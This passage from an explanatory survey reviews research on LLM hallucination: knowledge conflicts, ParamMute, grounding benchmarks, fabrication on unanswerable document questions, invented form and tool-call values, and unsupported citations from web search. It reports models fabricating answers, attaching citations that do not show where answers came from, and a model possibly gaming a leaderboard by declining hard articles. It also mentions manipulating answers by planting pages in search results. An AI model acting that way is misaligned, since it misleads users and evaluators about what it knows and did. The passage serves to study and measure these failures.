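| New probability (score divided by the total of 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

One drawback is that the model has to make two predictions for every token. The method also exaggerates differences that don't matter. If an article agrees with the model's memory but its style lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.90, the same adjustment lowers it further, to 0.81. The formula also doesn't account for whether the article is true, so it strengthens the influence of a false article as much as that of an accurate one.

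### ParamMute

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tried to weaken the model's memory itself. Each layer of a transformer contains a *feed-forward network*, and earlier research suggests that these networks hold much of what the model has memorized. The network's output is a weighted sum

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $v_j$ is a list of numbers that neuron $j$ can contribute, and $a_j$ measures how strongly the input activates that neuron.

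Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each question five times without a text and kept the questions that got the same answer at least three times. Two larger models then judged whether that answer contradicted a passage containing the correct one. For each layer, they compared the share of active neurons for answers that contradicted the passage with the share for answers that agreed with it. In layers 20 to 29, the share was higher for the contradicting answers. Their method, ParamMute, picks the eight layers with the largest gaps and multiplies the output of their feed-forward networks by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 0, which switched these networks off.

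The second step is further training on questions with passages. One part of the training makes the correct answer $y^*$ more probable when the model has the passage. Another adds the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-\log P(y^*\mid q,c)+\log P(y^*\mid q)\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ is the passage. The penalty disappears only when the passage raises the log-probability of the correct answer by at least the margin $\gamma$. The model can achieve this by using the passage better or by getting worse at answering without it.

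The next table compares several remedies on the same model. The first two result columns show averages over six sets of real passages, where the text was right and the model's memory was wrong. The other two show results for question answering with deliberately false texts. The decoding method is COIECD, a variant of context-aware decoding that limits the adjustment according to how spread out the probabilities are.

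| Method | Real passages: text's answer | Real passages: memory's answer | False texts: text's answer | False texts: memory's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.4% | 10.9% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Presenting the text as someone's opinion | 55.6% | 7.9% | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| COIECD | 62.8% | 10.3% | 71.7% | 15.3% |
| Training with some false texts (KAFT) | 69.2% | 6.9% | 82.0% | 5.6% |
| ParamMute | 69.5% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 3.7% |

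COIECD worked very well on false texts but had almost no average effect on real passages, where it improved results on four sets and worsened them on two. The baseline figures suggest that many errors on real passages didn't come from memory, so giving the text more weight relative to memory did little to fix them. On these passages, the unmodified model gave its remembered answer only 10.9% of the time, and roughly a quarter of its answers matched neither the text nor its memory.

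ParamMute did better, mostly because of its training. With the training but no suppression, the model gave the text's answer 69.47% of the time on the real passages, against 69.54% for the full method. Suppression did reduce answers from memory, from 7.0% to 6.2%. Only training the model on some false texts gave nearly the same results as ParamMute on real passages, and the model followed the text slightly more often on false passages.

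The method severely reduces the model's recall. Huang and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. A perplexity of 28 is equivalent to choosing each token from 28 equally likely ones. Without a passage, the perplexity of the correct answer was 28 for the original model, 262 after suppression alone and too high to measure after the full method. With a passage, it fell from 7.4 to 1.6. The model had already answered these questions incorrectly from memory, so the figures don't show how many correct facts it lost. But a model changed in this way is suitable only for tasks where it always has a text, and it would have little knowledge left for detecting errors in that text.

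### Should a model follow a false text?

That loss matters only if the model is supposed to notice errors in the text, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Many tests score the model as correct when it follows the text. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) replaces correct answers in passages with random ones and treats the replacement as the answer "an accurate LLM" should give. Other tests count that answer as an error. The table shows how several tests would score a model when the text is wrong and its memory is right.

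| Test | Gives the text's answer | Gives the answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | Success | Failure |
| *ClashEval* | Failure | Success |
| *Harmful Factuality*, summaries | Success | Failure |
| *Task Matters*, told to use the text | Success | Failure |
| *Task Matters*, told to use memory | Failure | Success |

GPT-4o did badly on both FaithEval, where following a false text counts as correct, and ClashEval, where it counts as an error. It followed false texts 47.5% of the time in FaithEval and 60.8% of the time in ClashEval. The questions differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but making GPT-4o follow every text more often would have improved its FaithEval result and worsened its ClashEval result.

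How a model should handle a contradiction between the text and its memory depends on the task. A summary of a witness statement should keep the witness's mistakes, but someone who pastes in a web page and asks whether a treatment is safe wants to know if the page is wrong.

Judge models can also confuse whether an answer matches the expected one with whether its advice is safe. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil and sandpaper for toothache. A model had to answer from this passage whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer was yes. The model repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, whose task was to check the answer against the expected one, marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

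A model should not always trust its memory over the text, because its memory may be out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that Argentina were football's world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A correct report of that final contradicts the memory of a model trained before it, just as a false report would, so the contradiction alone isn't enough to distinguish an update from an error. But a model that accepts every text is easy to manipulate, because anyone who can get a page into its search results can change its answers.

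In many cases, the best answer is to report what the text contains and point out the disagreement, as in "The article gives 1978, but other information suggests 1982." The user then gets the source's claim unaltered and a reason to check it. Most of these tests have no clear category for such an answer. Li and colleagues put summaries that mention both versions in a category called "dual presence", which counts a careful correction the same as a muddled sentence that treats two names as two people.

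Models aren't yet reliable at this, either. When Sun and colleagues supplied two conflicting passages and expected both answers, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of about 60 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67 when it was not. Users can get better results by stating which source to prioritize, since the leading models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed such instructions closely. But a user who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to ask for a check. Jeripity Venkata suggests a standing instruction to check claims from unverified sources against the model's own knowledge, but did not test it against deliberate attacks.

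## What models add to a text and what they invent when it is silent

Even a text that does not contradict what a model learned in training leaves much out. The model may fill these gaps even when instructed not to.

### Summaries under a strict instruction

Vectara tells every model on its leaderboard, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." In late 2025 the company replaced its test articles, and the share of summaries with hallucinations rose sharply. At the launch of the new version, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

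Hallucination rates rose because the test got harder, not because the models got worse. The old version used 1,000 short articles, and so many models did well on it that their scores bunched at the top. The new one has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a reference manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it starts up. The simpler half includes a first-person article about panic attacks. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length.

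Part of the effect of length is arithmetic. Vectara's detector gives each summary a single verdict, and a summary can be up to a fifth as long as the article. Suppose each claim has an independent chance $e$ of being unsupported, and one such claim is enough to fail the summary. A summary with $n$ claims then fails with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n .$$

If the error rate per claim, $e$, is 0.2%, a summary with 10 claims has a 2% chance of containing an error and one with 100 claims has an 18% chance, even though each claim is equally reliable in both.

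It is harder to explain why a small model did better than the leading ones. The instruction forbids inference, so a model breaks it by drawing even a correct conclusion from the article, and models that reason at length may do this more often. This is a guess, because Vectara publishes a single error rate that doesn't separate sensible inferences from misreadings. The rate also leaves out articles that a model declined to summarize, so a model could improve its score by declining the difficult ones. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized and limits its top 25 to models that summarized at least 95%.

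Vectara sells the detector and software for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The detector also flags some supported statements and misses some unsupported ones. Even so, so many leading models would probably not have exceeded 10% if a clear instruction nearly eliminated additions, as people who favor giving models a text to work from hope.

### Recall, search and reading in one set of tests

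Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests the same models on recall, search and reading, so it can show whether a model that is good at one is also good at the others. One recall question asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. One search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which takes several searches. The reading test is FACTS Grounding, and a fourth test uses images.

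Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the percentage of questions or prompts that eight of them got right.

| Model | Recall | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
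| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

A model can be good at recall and poor at staying within a document, or the reverse. OpenAI's o3 answered nearly twice as many recall questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored only about half as high on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the two judges for the grounding test, but the bias Jacovi and colleagues measured in an earlier panel is far too small to explain the 34-point gap.

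Newer models weren't always better at grounding, either. Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search and 35% fewer on recall. But its failure rate on grounding rose from 25.8% to 31.0%, more than the margins of error would explain. It also did poorly on Vectara's leaderboard. The training that improved its search and recall seems to have done little to make it more faithful to a document, and may have made it less faithful.

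Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 from memory and 69.0 from a document, but this doesn't show that it is more reliable from memory. The tests use different questions, which Cheng and colleagues selected in different ways. For the recall test, they kept only questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong. For the search test, they dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. About a third of the search questions come from sets that also excluded any question an earlier Gemini model could answer with search. Changing these filters would raise or lower a whole column of the table. The filters may also have put Google's models at a disadvantage in the search test, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score of the 15 models.

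The tests also score different things. A recall question has one short answer, but a grounding response may contain dozens of claims and fails if any is unsupported. If each claim had a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 18 claims would pass about 70% of the time by the formula above. The grounding judges also reject some good responses, which lowers the scores further.

Comparisons within a column are safer, but accuracy alone can still mislead because it counts abstentions as failures. On the search test, Grok 4 scored two points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but it also gave wrong answers to about 19% of the questions, compared with 10% for Opus, which abstained more often. To find out whether supplying a text works better than recall, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without the text, as Wei and colleagues did with small models.

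### Questions the documents can't answer

A grounding score combines misreadings, additions and inventions. To isolate inventions, a researcher can ask a model about something the documents definitely don't contain. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did this with RIKER, the benchmark that builds documents around made-up facts.

In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), a program generates the documents from a database that it fills with invented facts. For a collection of leases, the database holds the landlords, tenants, dates and rents, and records which clauses each lease lacks. Templates turn this data into documents that vary in tone, section order and standard wording. No language model takes part, so none can distort the facts. The facts are also consistent across documents, as they would be in a real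 company. If a personnel file names someone's manager, the other files match. This lets the program generate questions that combine documents, such as the total rent one landlord collects in a given month, and get the right answer from the database.

Some questions are traps that ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig defines the fabrication rate as the share of these questions that a model gets wrong. The published rates combine both kinds, although users are probably more likely to ask about a missing detail in a real lease than about a tenant who doesn't exist.

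The 2026 study covered 35 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. It tested each model eight times at each of four settings, using 172 billion tokens in total. With 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 24,000 words), the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5, and the median was about 25%. These figures are each model's best result over all the settings, so users who haven't tuned a model's settings should expect somewhat more fabrication.

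The table shows how the rate changed with the length of the documents.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

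At 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated more than 10% of the time. But Roig could test only 11 models at that length, because the others weren't built for it. The untested models included the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, so the result gives no reason to think that 10% is a lower limit.

Context length affected fabrication far more in some models than in others. GLM 4.6 officially handles 200,000 tokens, yet its fabrication rate at that length was ten times its rate at 32,000. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only three points. RIKER lengthens the context by adding documents, which also adds names and figures similar to those in the question. A single long report with few similar names might lead to fewer fabrications.

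### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but at the same setting it fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions, which the text doesn't answer. Anyone who tested it only on answerable questions would think it fairly reliable.

Llama 4 Maverick found more of the facts than GLM 4.5 Air (96.7% versus 91.1%), but it also fabricated answers to the trap questions about five times as often (28.7% versus 5.8%).

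Roig concludes that finding facts and refusing to fabricate them are distinct abilities, which seems plausible. To find a tenant's rent, a model has to match the name in the question with a name in a lease and copy the figure near it. To decline, it has to establish that nothing in the collection matches, even though a lease with a similar name may contain a plausible figure. A model that always answers could get every ordinary question right and every trap question wrong, while one that always declines would do the opposite, so the two scores should be read together.

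Still, models that are good at finding facts tend to be good at avoiding fabrication. The seven models with the best overall accuracy at 32,000 tokens all found more than 91% of the facts and fabricated less than 8% of the time. Most of the weakest models were bad at both. Skill at finding facts is therefore some evidence that a model will decline when the text has no answer, but not sufficient evidence.

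RIKER moderately supports the guessing theory's prediction that models invent most when the text is silent. The median model got about 12% of the ordinary single-document questions wrong, but fabricated answers to about 25% of the trap questions, which the text does not answer. The pattern is less consistent among the best models, since GLM 4.5 erred about equally often on both kinds of question.

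The theory also implies that training should matter more than size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rate was 40.0% with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. Every GLM model had a lower rate than all three. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes largely from training. That seems right, but the families differ in their training data and design as well as their rewards, so we can't conclude from this comparison that rewards made the difference.

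### The temperature setting

People who use models on business documents often set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. Higher temperatures make the choice more random. Roig argues that a temperature of zero can increase fabrication, because a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

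That count makes a temperature of zero look worse than it was, because three of the four settings were above zero. If temperature had no effect, one of those three should have had the lowest fabrication rate in about three-quarters of the 90 combinations. Instead, zero had the lowest rate in 42 of them, nearly half. Someone who had to pick one of the four settings without testing would have had the best chance of getting the lowest rate with zero.

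The case against a temperature of zero is stronger for long documents, where models sometimes got stuck in endless repetition. This happened up to 48 times as often at zero as at 1. Temperature otherwise made little difference to overall accuracy. A given model's best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points in accuracy, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

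Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an interest in how companies choose models. But Roig released all the data, including the models' raw answers, so other researchers can check the scoring. The larger limitation is that the study tested only open models, the newest of which are now at least nine months old. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better, given how much abstention improved on AA-Omniscience within a year.

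RIKER's leases are also tidier than real ones. Roig describes success on them as necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on real documents.

### Forms with required fields

Companies often want the facts in a document put into a form or table that other software can use. RIKER's ordinary questions are a simple version of this task, and its results suggest how much it matters when the document has no information for a field.

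Take a form with 20 fields and a lease that contains the information for only 15 of them. A model with the median error rates would make about three mistakes per form, and more than 40% of them would be invented entries in the five fields that should be blank. With GLM 4.5's error rates, there would be less than one mistake in every two forms. (This assumes that models fill in forms as accurately as they answer questions, which may not be true.)

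Tables that combine information from several documents are harder still. On questions that required combining documents, Qwen3 Coder 480B scored 93% with 32,000 tokens of documents and 61% with 200,000, although it still got 82% of the single-document questions right at the longer length. If a model adds up the rent from a set of leases and overlooks one, the total is wrong and nothing in the table shows the mistake.

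The design of a form can make invention more likely. Suppose someone wants to enter Marrick Gauges in a supplier database and gives the model a profile that never mentions when the firm began. The form has a required field for the founding year, which accepts only a four-digit number. Many systems enforce such a format by blocking any output that doesn't fit it. If $F$ is the set of entries the form allows, the probability of an allowed entry $y$ becomes

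$$p_{\text{form}}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{z\in F}p(z)},$$

and every other entry gets zero. (Real systems apply the rule one token at a time, but the effect is similar.)

Suppose the model would have given "not stated" a probability of 90%, "1982" 4%, "1980" 3% and other years 3% between them. The form doesn't allow "not stated", so the probabilities of the years are scaled up to total 100%. "1982" rises from 4% to 40% and becomes the most likely entry. The database receives "1982" with no indication that "not stated" would have had a probability of 90%.

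Even without such blocking, models seem unlikely to leave a field empty. The closest evidence comes from *tool calls*, structured requests that a model sends to another program. A request to book a flight, for example, has fields for the departure city, destination and date. The model fills them in from its conversation with a user, much as it would fill in a form from a document.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested whether two small models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, invent details that a user hasn't given. A simulated user deliberately gave incomplete instructions, such as "I want to fly to Sydney", and the models could ask for the missing details. A hidden list recorded which details the user had supplied so far. If a model sent a request with a date that the user hadn't given, the date counted as a hallucination,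 even if it was the one the user wanted.

When the text didn't supply a value, models often invented one. In one set of 303 requests from Qwen3-4B, 35% contained an invented value, and in a second set of 522, based on real software interfaces, 21% did. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that would trigger the problem. A more informative result is that the models left out a value in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

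The risk of invention is especially high when the source gives only part of what a field requires. When a user said "2 PM" and the field needed a full date and time, the model kept the correct time and invented a date. A contract that says "payment is due in March" could cause the same error if the field requires an exact date.

### Why invented entries are hard to spot

A simple check is to search the document for each value in the form. That would catch "1982" in the Marrick example, since the year isn't in the profile. If the model entered "1985" as the founding year, the search would miss the error, because 1985 is in the profile as the year the firm moved to Hull. The search also produces false alarms when a model correctly converts "sixty people" to "60".

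Another idea is to rely on the model's uncertainty. Naser's repetition check did this for scholarly references, but it doesn't seem to work for form fields, where there may be one obvious guess. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that the models often gave invented values probabilities above 80% and were sometimes unsure about values the user had stated.

One detector based on uncertainty used the token probabilities, and another compared the meanings of several sampled answers. On tasks like those used for tuning, they had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5. On the real software interfaces, both scored slightly below 0.5.

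Invented values could, however, be detected from the model's internal state. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a small add-on to read that state while the model wrote a request and to name any invented value, as in "ungrounded: date". It had an AUROC of 0.97 on the familiar kind of task and 0.93 on the real interfaces, and on the familiar tasks it named the right field more than 80% of the time. The add-on put the probability that the request would contain an invention below 20% before the model began filling in the fields, and at 95% when the model wrote the name of a field for which it had no information. As with unfamiliar names, a model's internal state can indicate that something is missing while the model still produces a value.

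The add-on did worse with the Llama model, where its AUROC on the real interfaces was 0.65. It also needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of closed models don't have. A separate judge model that read only the text came close to it with Qwen3-4B, at 0.92 and 0.88, so a company that uses a closed model has a workable alternative. The judge was less useful when false alarms had to be rare. When 1% of sound requests were wrongly flagged, it caught 28% of the inventions and the add-on caught 39%.

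### Blank fields, quotations and second checks

The easiest remedy is to let every field take the value "not stated". In the Marrick example, this alone would make the right entry the most likely one. Fields with only two options need it too. A hospital record that never mentions allergies is different from one that says the patient has none, but a form with only "yes" and "no" makes the model treat them alike.

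The FaithEval results for texts without an answer showed that letting a model leave a field blank isn't enough on its own. Rewarding abstention in training can help, but it also makes the model withhold some right answers, so anyone who adds a "not stated" option should count the facts the model misses because of it. If the model sees only the passages that a search program picked out, "not stated" means only that those passages don't contain the fact, which may still be elsewhere in the document.

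Developers can also ask the model to copy the sentence that supports each entry before giving the entry. A program can then check that the sentence is in the document, and a person can check the entry by reading one line instead of 50 pages. The evidence that copying first improves accuracy is indirect. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a conflict between the text and GPT-5.2's memory harmed the model's answers much more than its copying, so copying first might keep the entry closer to the text.

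But a quotation can be genuine and still not support the entry. Asked for Marrick's founding year, a model could copy "Marrick Gauges moved to Hull in 1985" and enter 1985, and a program that only checks that the sentence is in the text would accept it. The legal tools made the same kind of mistake when they cited real cases for the wrong claims. Requiring a quotation may also push the model to supply something when no suitable sentence exists, so it needs the option of answering that there is none. A strict rule of one quotation per entry would lose facts that can only be drawn from two sentences together.

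A second check can stop an invented value before it reaches the database. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used their add-on to block requests with invented values. They compared two error messages to the model, one that gave only hallucination as the reason for the block and one that named the invented value. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on the familiar kind of task.

| Check | Values sent that were right | Required values supplied | Sound requests blocked |
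|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 54.8% | none |
| General error message | 66.1% | 41.9% | 9.4% |
| Message naming the value | 69.8% | 54.4% | 2.9% |

Both messages made the values that passed the check more reliable, partly because blocked requests no longer counted. With the general message, the model often couldn't identify what to fix and guessed repeatedly, so it completed less of the task. With the specific message, it supplied almost as many of the required values as it had with no check and recovered from 37% of the blocks instead of 24%.

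Three in ten values were still wrong, although a stronger model would probably do better. A model in this experiment could also recover by asking the user for the missing detail, but a model reading a lease has nobody to ask. A message that names the invented value will therefore help only if the form lets the model leave that field blank.

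## Do web search and citations keep answers tied to their sources?

Quotations and second checks work on a document that someone has already chosen, but a chatbot with web search has to find its own. It usually cites the documents it finds so that users can see where a statement came from. Skeptics expect that many of the cited sources will be real but won't support the statements they are cited for.

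Checking whether an answer is tied to its sources requires opening the cited sources and reading them. Fan and colleagues automated this in HALLUHARD, the test of long conversations that also produced the comparison of obscure and invented titles.

### A test that reads the citations

HALLUHARD has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medicine and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test commercial legal tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from abstracts of scientific papers, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. It wrote the medical questions from clinical guidelines.

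After the tested model answers, a second language model plays an interested user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

The grading program extracts the claims that have a citation and samples five from each answer. For each claim, a judge model searches for the cited source, opens the full text (including PDFs) and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge searches the whole answer for software packages and functions that don't exist.

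Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind of failure with a claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In the example conversation on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a user asks for a simple way to test for hallucination. The model recommends SimpleQA, cites the right paper with the right details, and describes the questions as covering "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so a user who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

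The test's rules are strict. In law, for example, a reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a claim with several parts fails if the source supports only some of them. But the test ignores factual statements without a citation, so a model could make unsupported claims without affecting its score.

### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models, each with and without web search. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinated or, for programming, the share of whole answers.

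| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine, where both models had done very badly from memory. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus's rate in programming rose slightly with search, but chance could explain such small increases.

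Even the best average, 30.2%, is high for someone who wants to rely on the citations. The answers checked by hand contained about 12 claims each. At that rate, three or four claims in an answer of that length would fail.

Both models are now about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. Without search, the rate was 64.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning, released in August 2025, and 53.8% for its successor, released four months later. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, so the results for search cover only two companies' models.

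### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, Opus gave references that didn't exist or had wrong details for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These two failures overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim.

The second row of the next table shows the total minus the bad references. The remaining claims have a correct reference to a real source, but the source does not support them.

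| Research questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference missing or wrong | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Reference correct, claim unsupported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| All hallucinated claims | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed the share of claims cited to a real source that didn't support them. When GPT-5.2 cited a source correctly, the source failed to support the claim about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Opus with search.

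Both models therefore did what the skeptics predicted, although search clearly helped Opus with support as well as with references. Fan and colleagues think the models' choice of sources explains much of the difference between them. Opus cited far more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have only a title and a few lines from the search results, but it can still write a detailed claim about the paper's findings.

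This also fits the guessing theory's prediction about failed searches. A search tool that can read PDFs may be a fairly simple fix, since it would give the model the text it needs. But part of Opus's advantage could then come from citing sources that are easier to read, and an encyclopedia page may be a poor substitute for the original paper in a literature review.

Fan and colleagues offer another reason why cited sources fail to support claims more often than the references themselves are wrong. Paper titles appear across the web in reference lists and indexes, while details of a paper's methods usually appear only in its full text, so training gives a model much more practice with the title than with the contents. In programming answers, models similarly called nonexistent functions more often than they named nonexistent packages.

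### Later answers in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three answers of a conversation. A model takes the whole conversation as input for each reply, and Fan and colleagues think it builds on its own earlier mistakes, which are not marked as different from the rest of the text. They often saw the same wrong reference reappear.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers to research questions and later repeated 34 of them (about 20%). With reasoning, it repeated 19 of 152 (12.5%), and Opus repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

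Repeated references can't account for much of the increase in a model like Opus. A false statement can also mislead later answers that don't repeat its reference, and this count would miss those cases. The increase may also come from the questions getting harder. The model that played the user in legal conversations was instructed to be specific and to focus on precedents and principles, so its follow-ups may have asked for details that the opening question didn't need.

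In programming conversations, by contrast, later answers had fewer hallucinations. These conversations tended to begin with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model less opportunity to invent things. So a conversation doesn't necessarily become less reliable as it gets longer; that depends partly on whether the user later asks for new facts or for work on material already in the context.

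### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of references and on 92.5% of decisions about whether a reference supported a claim. The judge model matched the students' agreed labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of support decisions.

The judge differed from people on about one claim in eight. It did better than SAFE, which reads only the short extracts in Google's results and matched the students on 81.8% of decisions about support. If all of the judge's differences from people were false alarms, a measured error rate of 30% would really be about 18%, and if they were all missed errors, it would be about 42%. Neither extreme is likely. The comparison between search and no search is more reliable than the rates, because the same judge graded both.

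The sample also came from one subject. Agreement could be higher or lower on court opinions, which are long and often discuss arguments that the court later rejects.

### Why other tests find rates near 1%

By contrast, in its tests of GPT-5 with browsing on, OpenAI measured hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its models, on two sets of prompts from the LongFact test and on the biographies from FActScore. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family also got down to around 1% on LongFact without browsing. On HALLUHARD, however, the family's rates without search ranged from 64.8% to 85.1%.

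Part of the gap comes from differences in how obscure the facts are. Most questions in LongFact and similar tests are about subjects that the web covers extensively. Short questions have become easy too, because a search often finds the whole answer. GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there was little room for improvement.

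The programming results show the effect of obscurity most clearly, because they don't depend on citations. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of its answers about Python, the most widely discussed of the four programming languages, and in more than 60% of those about Elixir and Scala. But the gap was much smaller for better models. GPT-5.2 with reasoning hallucinated in 30.0% of its answers about Python and 34.0% of those about Scala.

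But obscurity can't explain everything, because some of the HALLUHARD questions are about textbook subjects, such as how survival analysis, a standard statistical method, handles incomplete observations, or what role protein kinase inhibitors play in treating cancer. A good model would probably make few outright errors on either.

Without search, a language model can't easily cite a particular document for each sentence and describe that document accurately, because it has to reconstruct both the source and the fact from memory. HALLUHARD counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited paper doesn't contain it, while a test of factuality would count it as correct.

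The two sets of results are compatible because a chatbot can be right about a well-known subject almost all the time and still be unreliable about who established each point. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to someone who wants an explanation of survival analysis, and Fan and colleagues' are more relevant to someone who plans to copy the references into a paper.

### Citations attached after the fact

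A citation normally implies that the writer got the statement from the source. But a model can first produce an answer from parametric memory and then find a page that seems to match.

Suppose a chatbot's weights favor 1974 as the year Marrick Gauges was founded. It writes "1974", then searches and links to a company profile that gives the same year. A user who opens the link will find the answer confirmed, but the profile had no influence on it. If the weights had favored 1982, the chatbot might have written that instead and linked to the same profile, or to a page about another firm called Marrick.

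A reader can't tell from the citation whether the model took the year from the profile or produced the year first and then cited the profile. A researcher can test this by changing the year in the profile and asking again. If the chatbot still answers 1974 and cites the profile, the year didn't come from the page.

The experiments on knowledge conflicts made this kind of change. Leading models nearly always followed a single false sentence supplied with the question, so a citation to that sentence would have correctly shown where the answer came from. But search results often disagree, and when passages conflicted, the models in Jian Xie and colleagues' study favored the one that matched their memory. A chatbot choosing among ten pages can do the same, and its citation will then make it look as if the answer came from the search rather than from memory.

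HALLUHARD can't detect this, because its judge checks only whether the source supports the claim. Fan and colleagues treat a source that can be found and verified as evidence that the model drew on it. That is reasonable for a rough measure, but it doesn't follow, because the model could have learned the same fact elsewhere.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, provide some indirect evidence. The AI startup Oumi analyzed them for *The New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). With the Gemini 3 model, the overviews were correct 91% of the time, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct answers. So only about 40% of all answers were both correct and supported by their links, while about 51% were correct but unsupported.

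Some of those correct but unsupported answers probably came from the model's memory, and others from pages that the overview used but didn't link. Either way, the links didn't show how Google's system reached the answer. This does no immediate harm when the answers are right, but users can't tell them from wrong answers by following the links.

### Can users check the answers?

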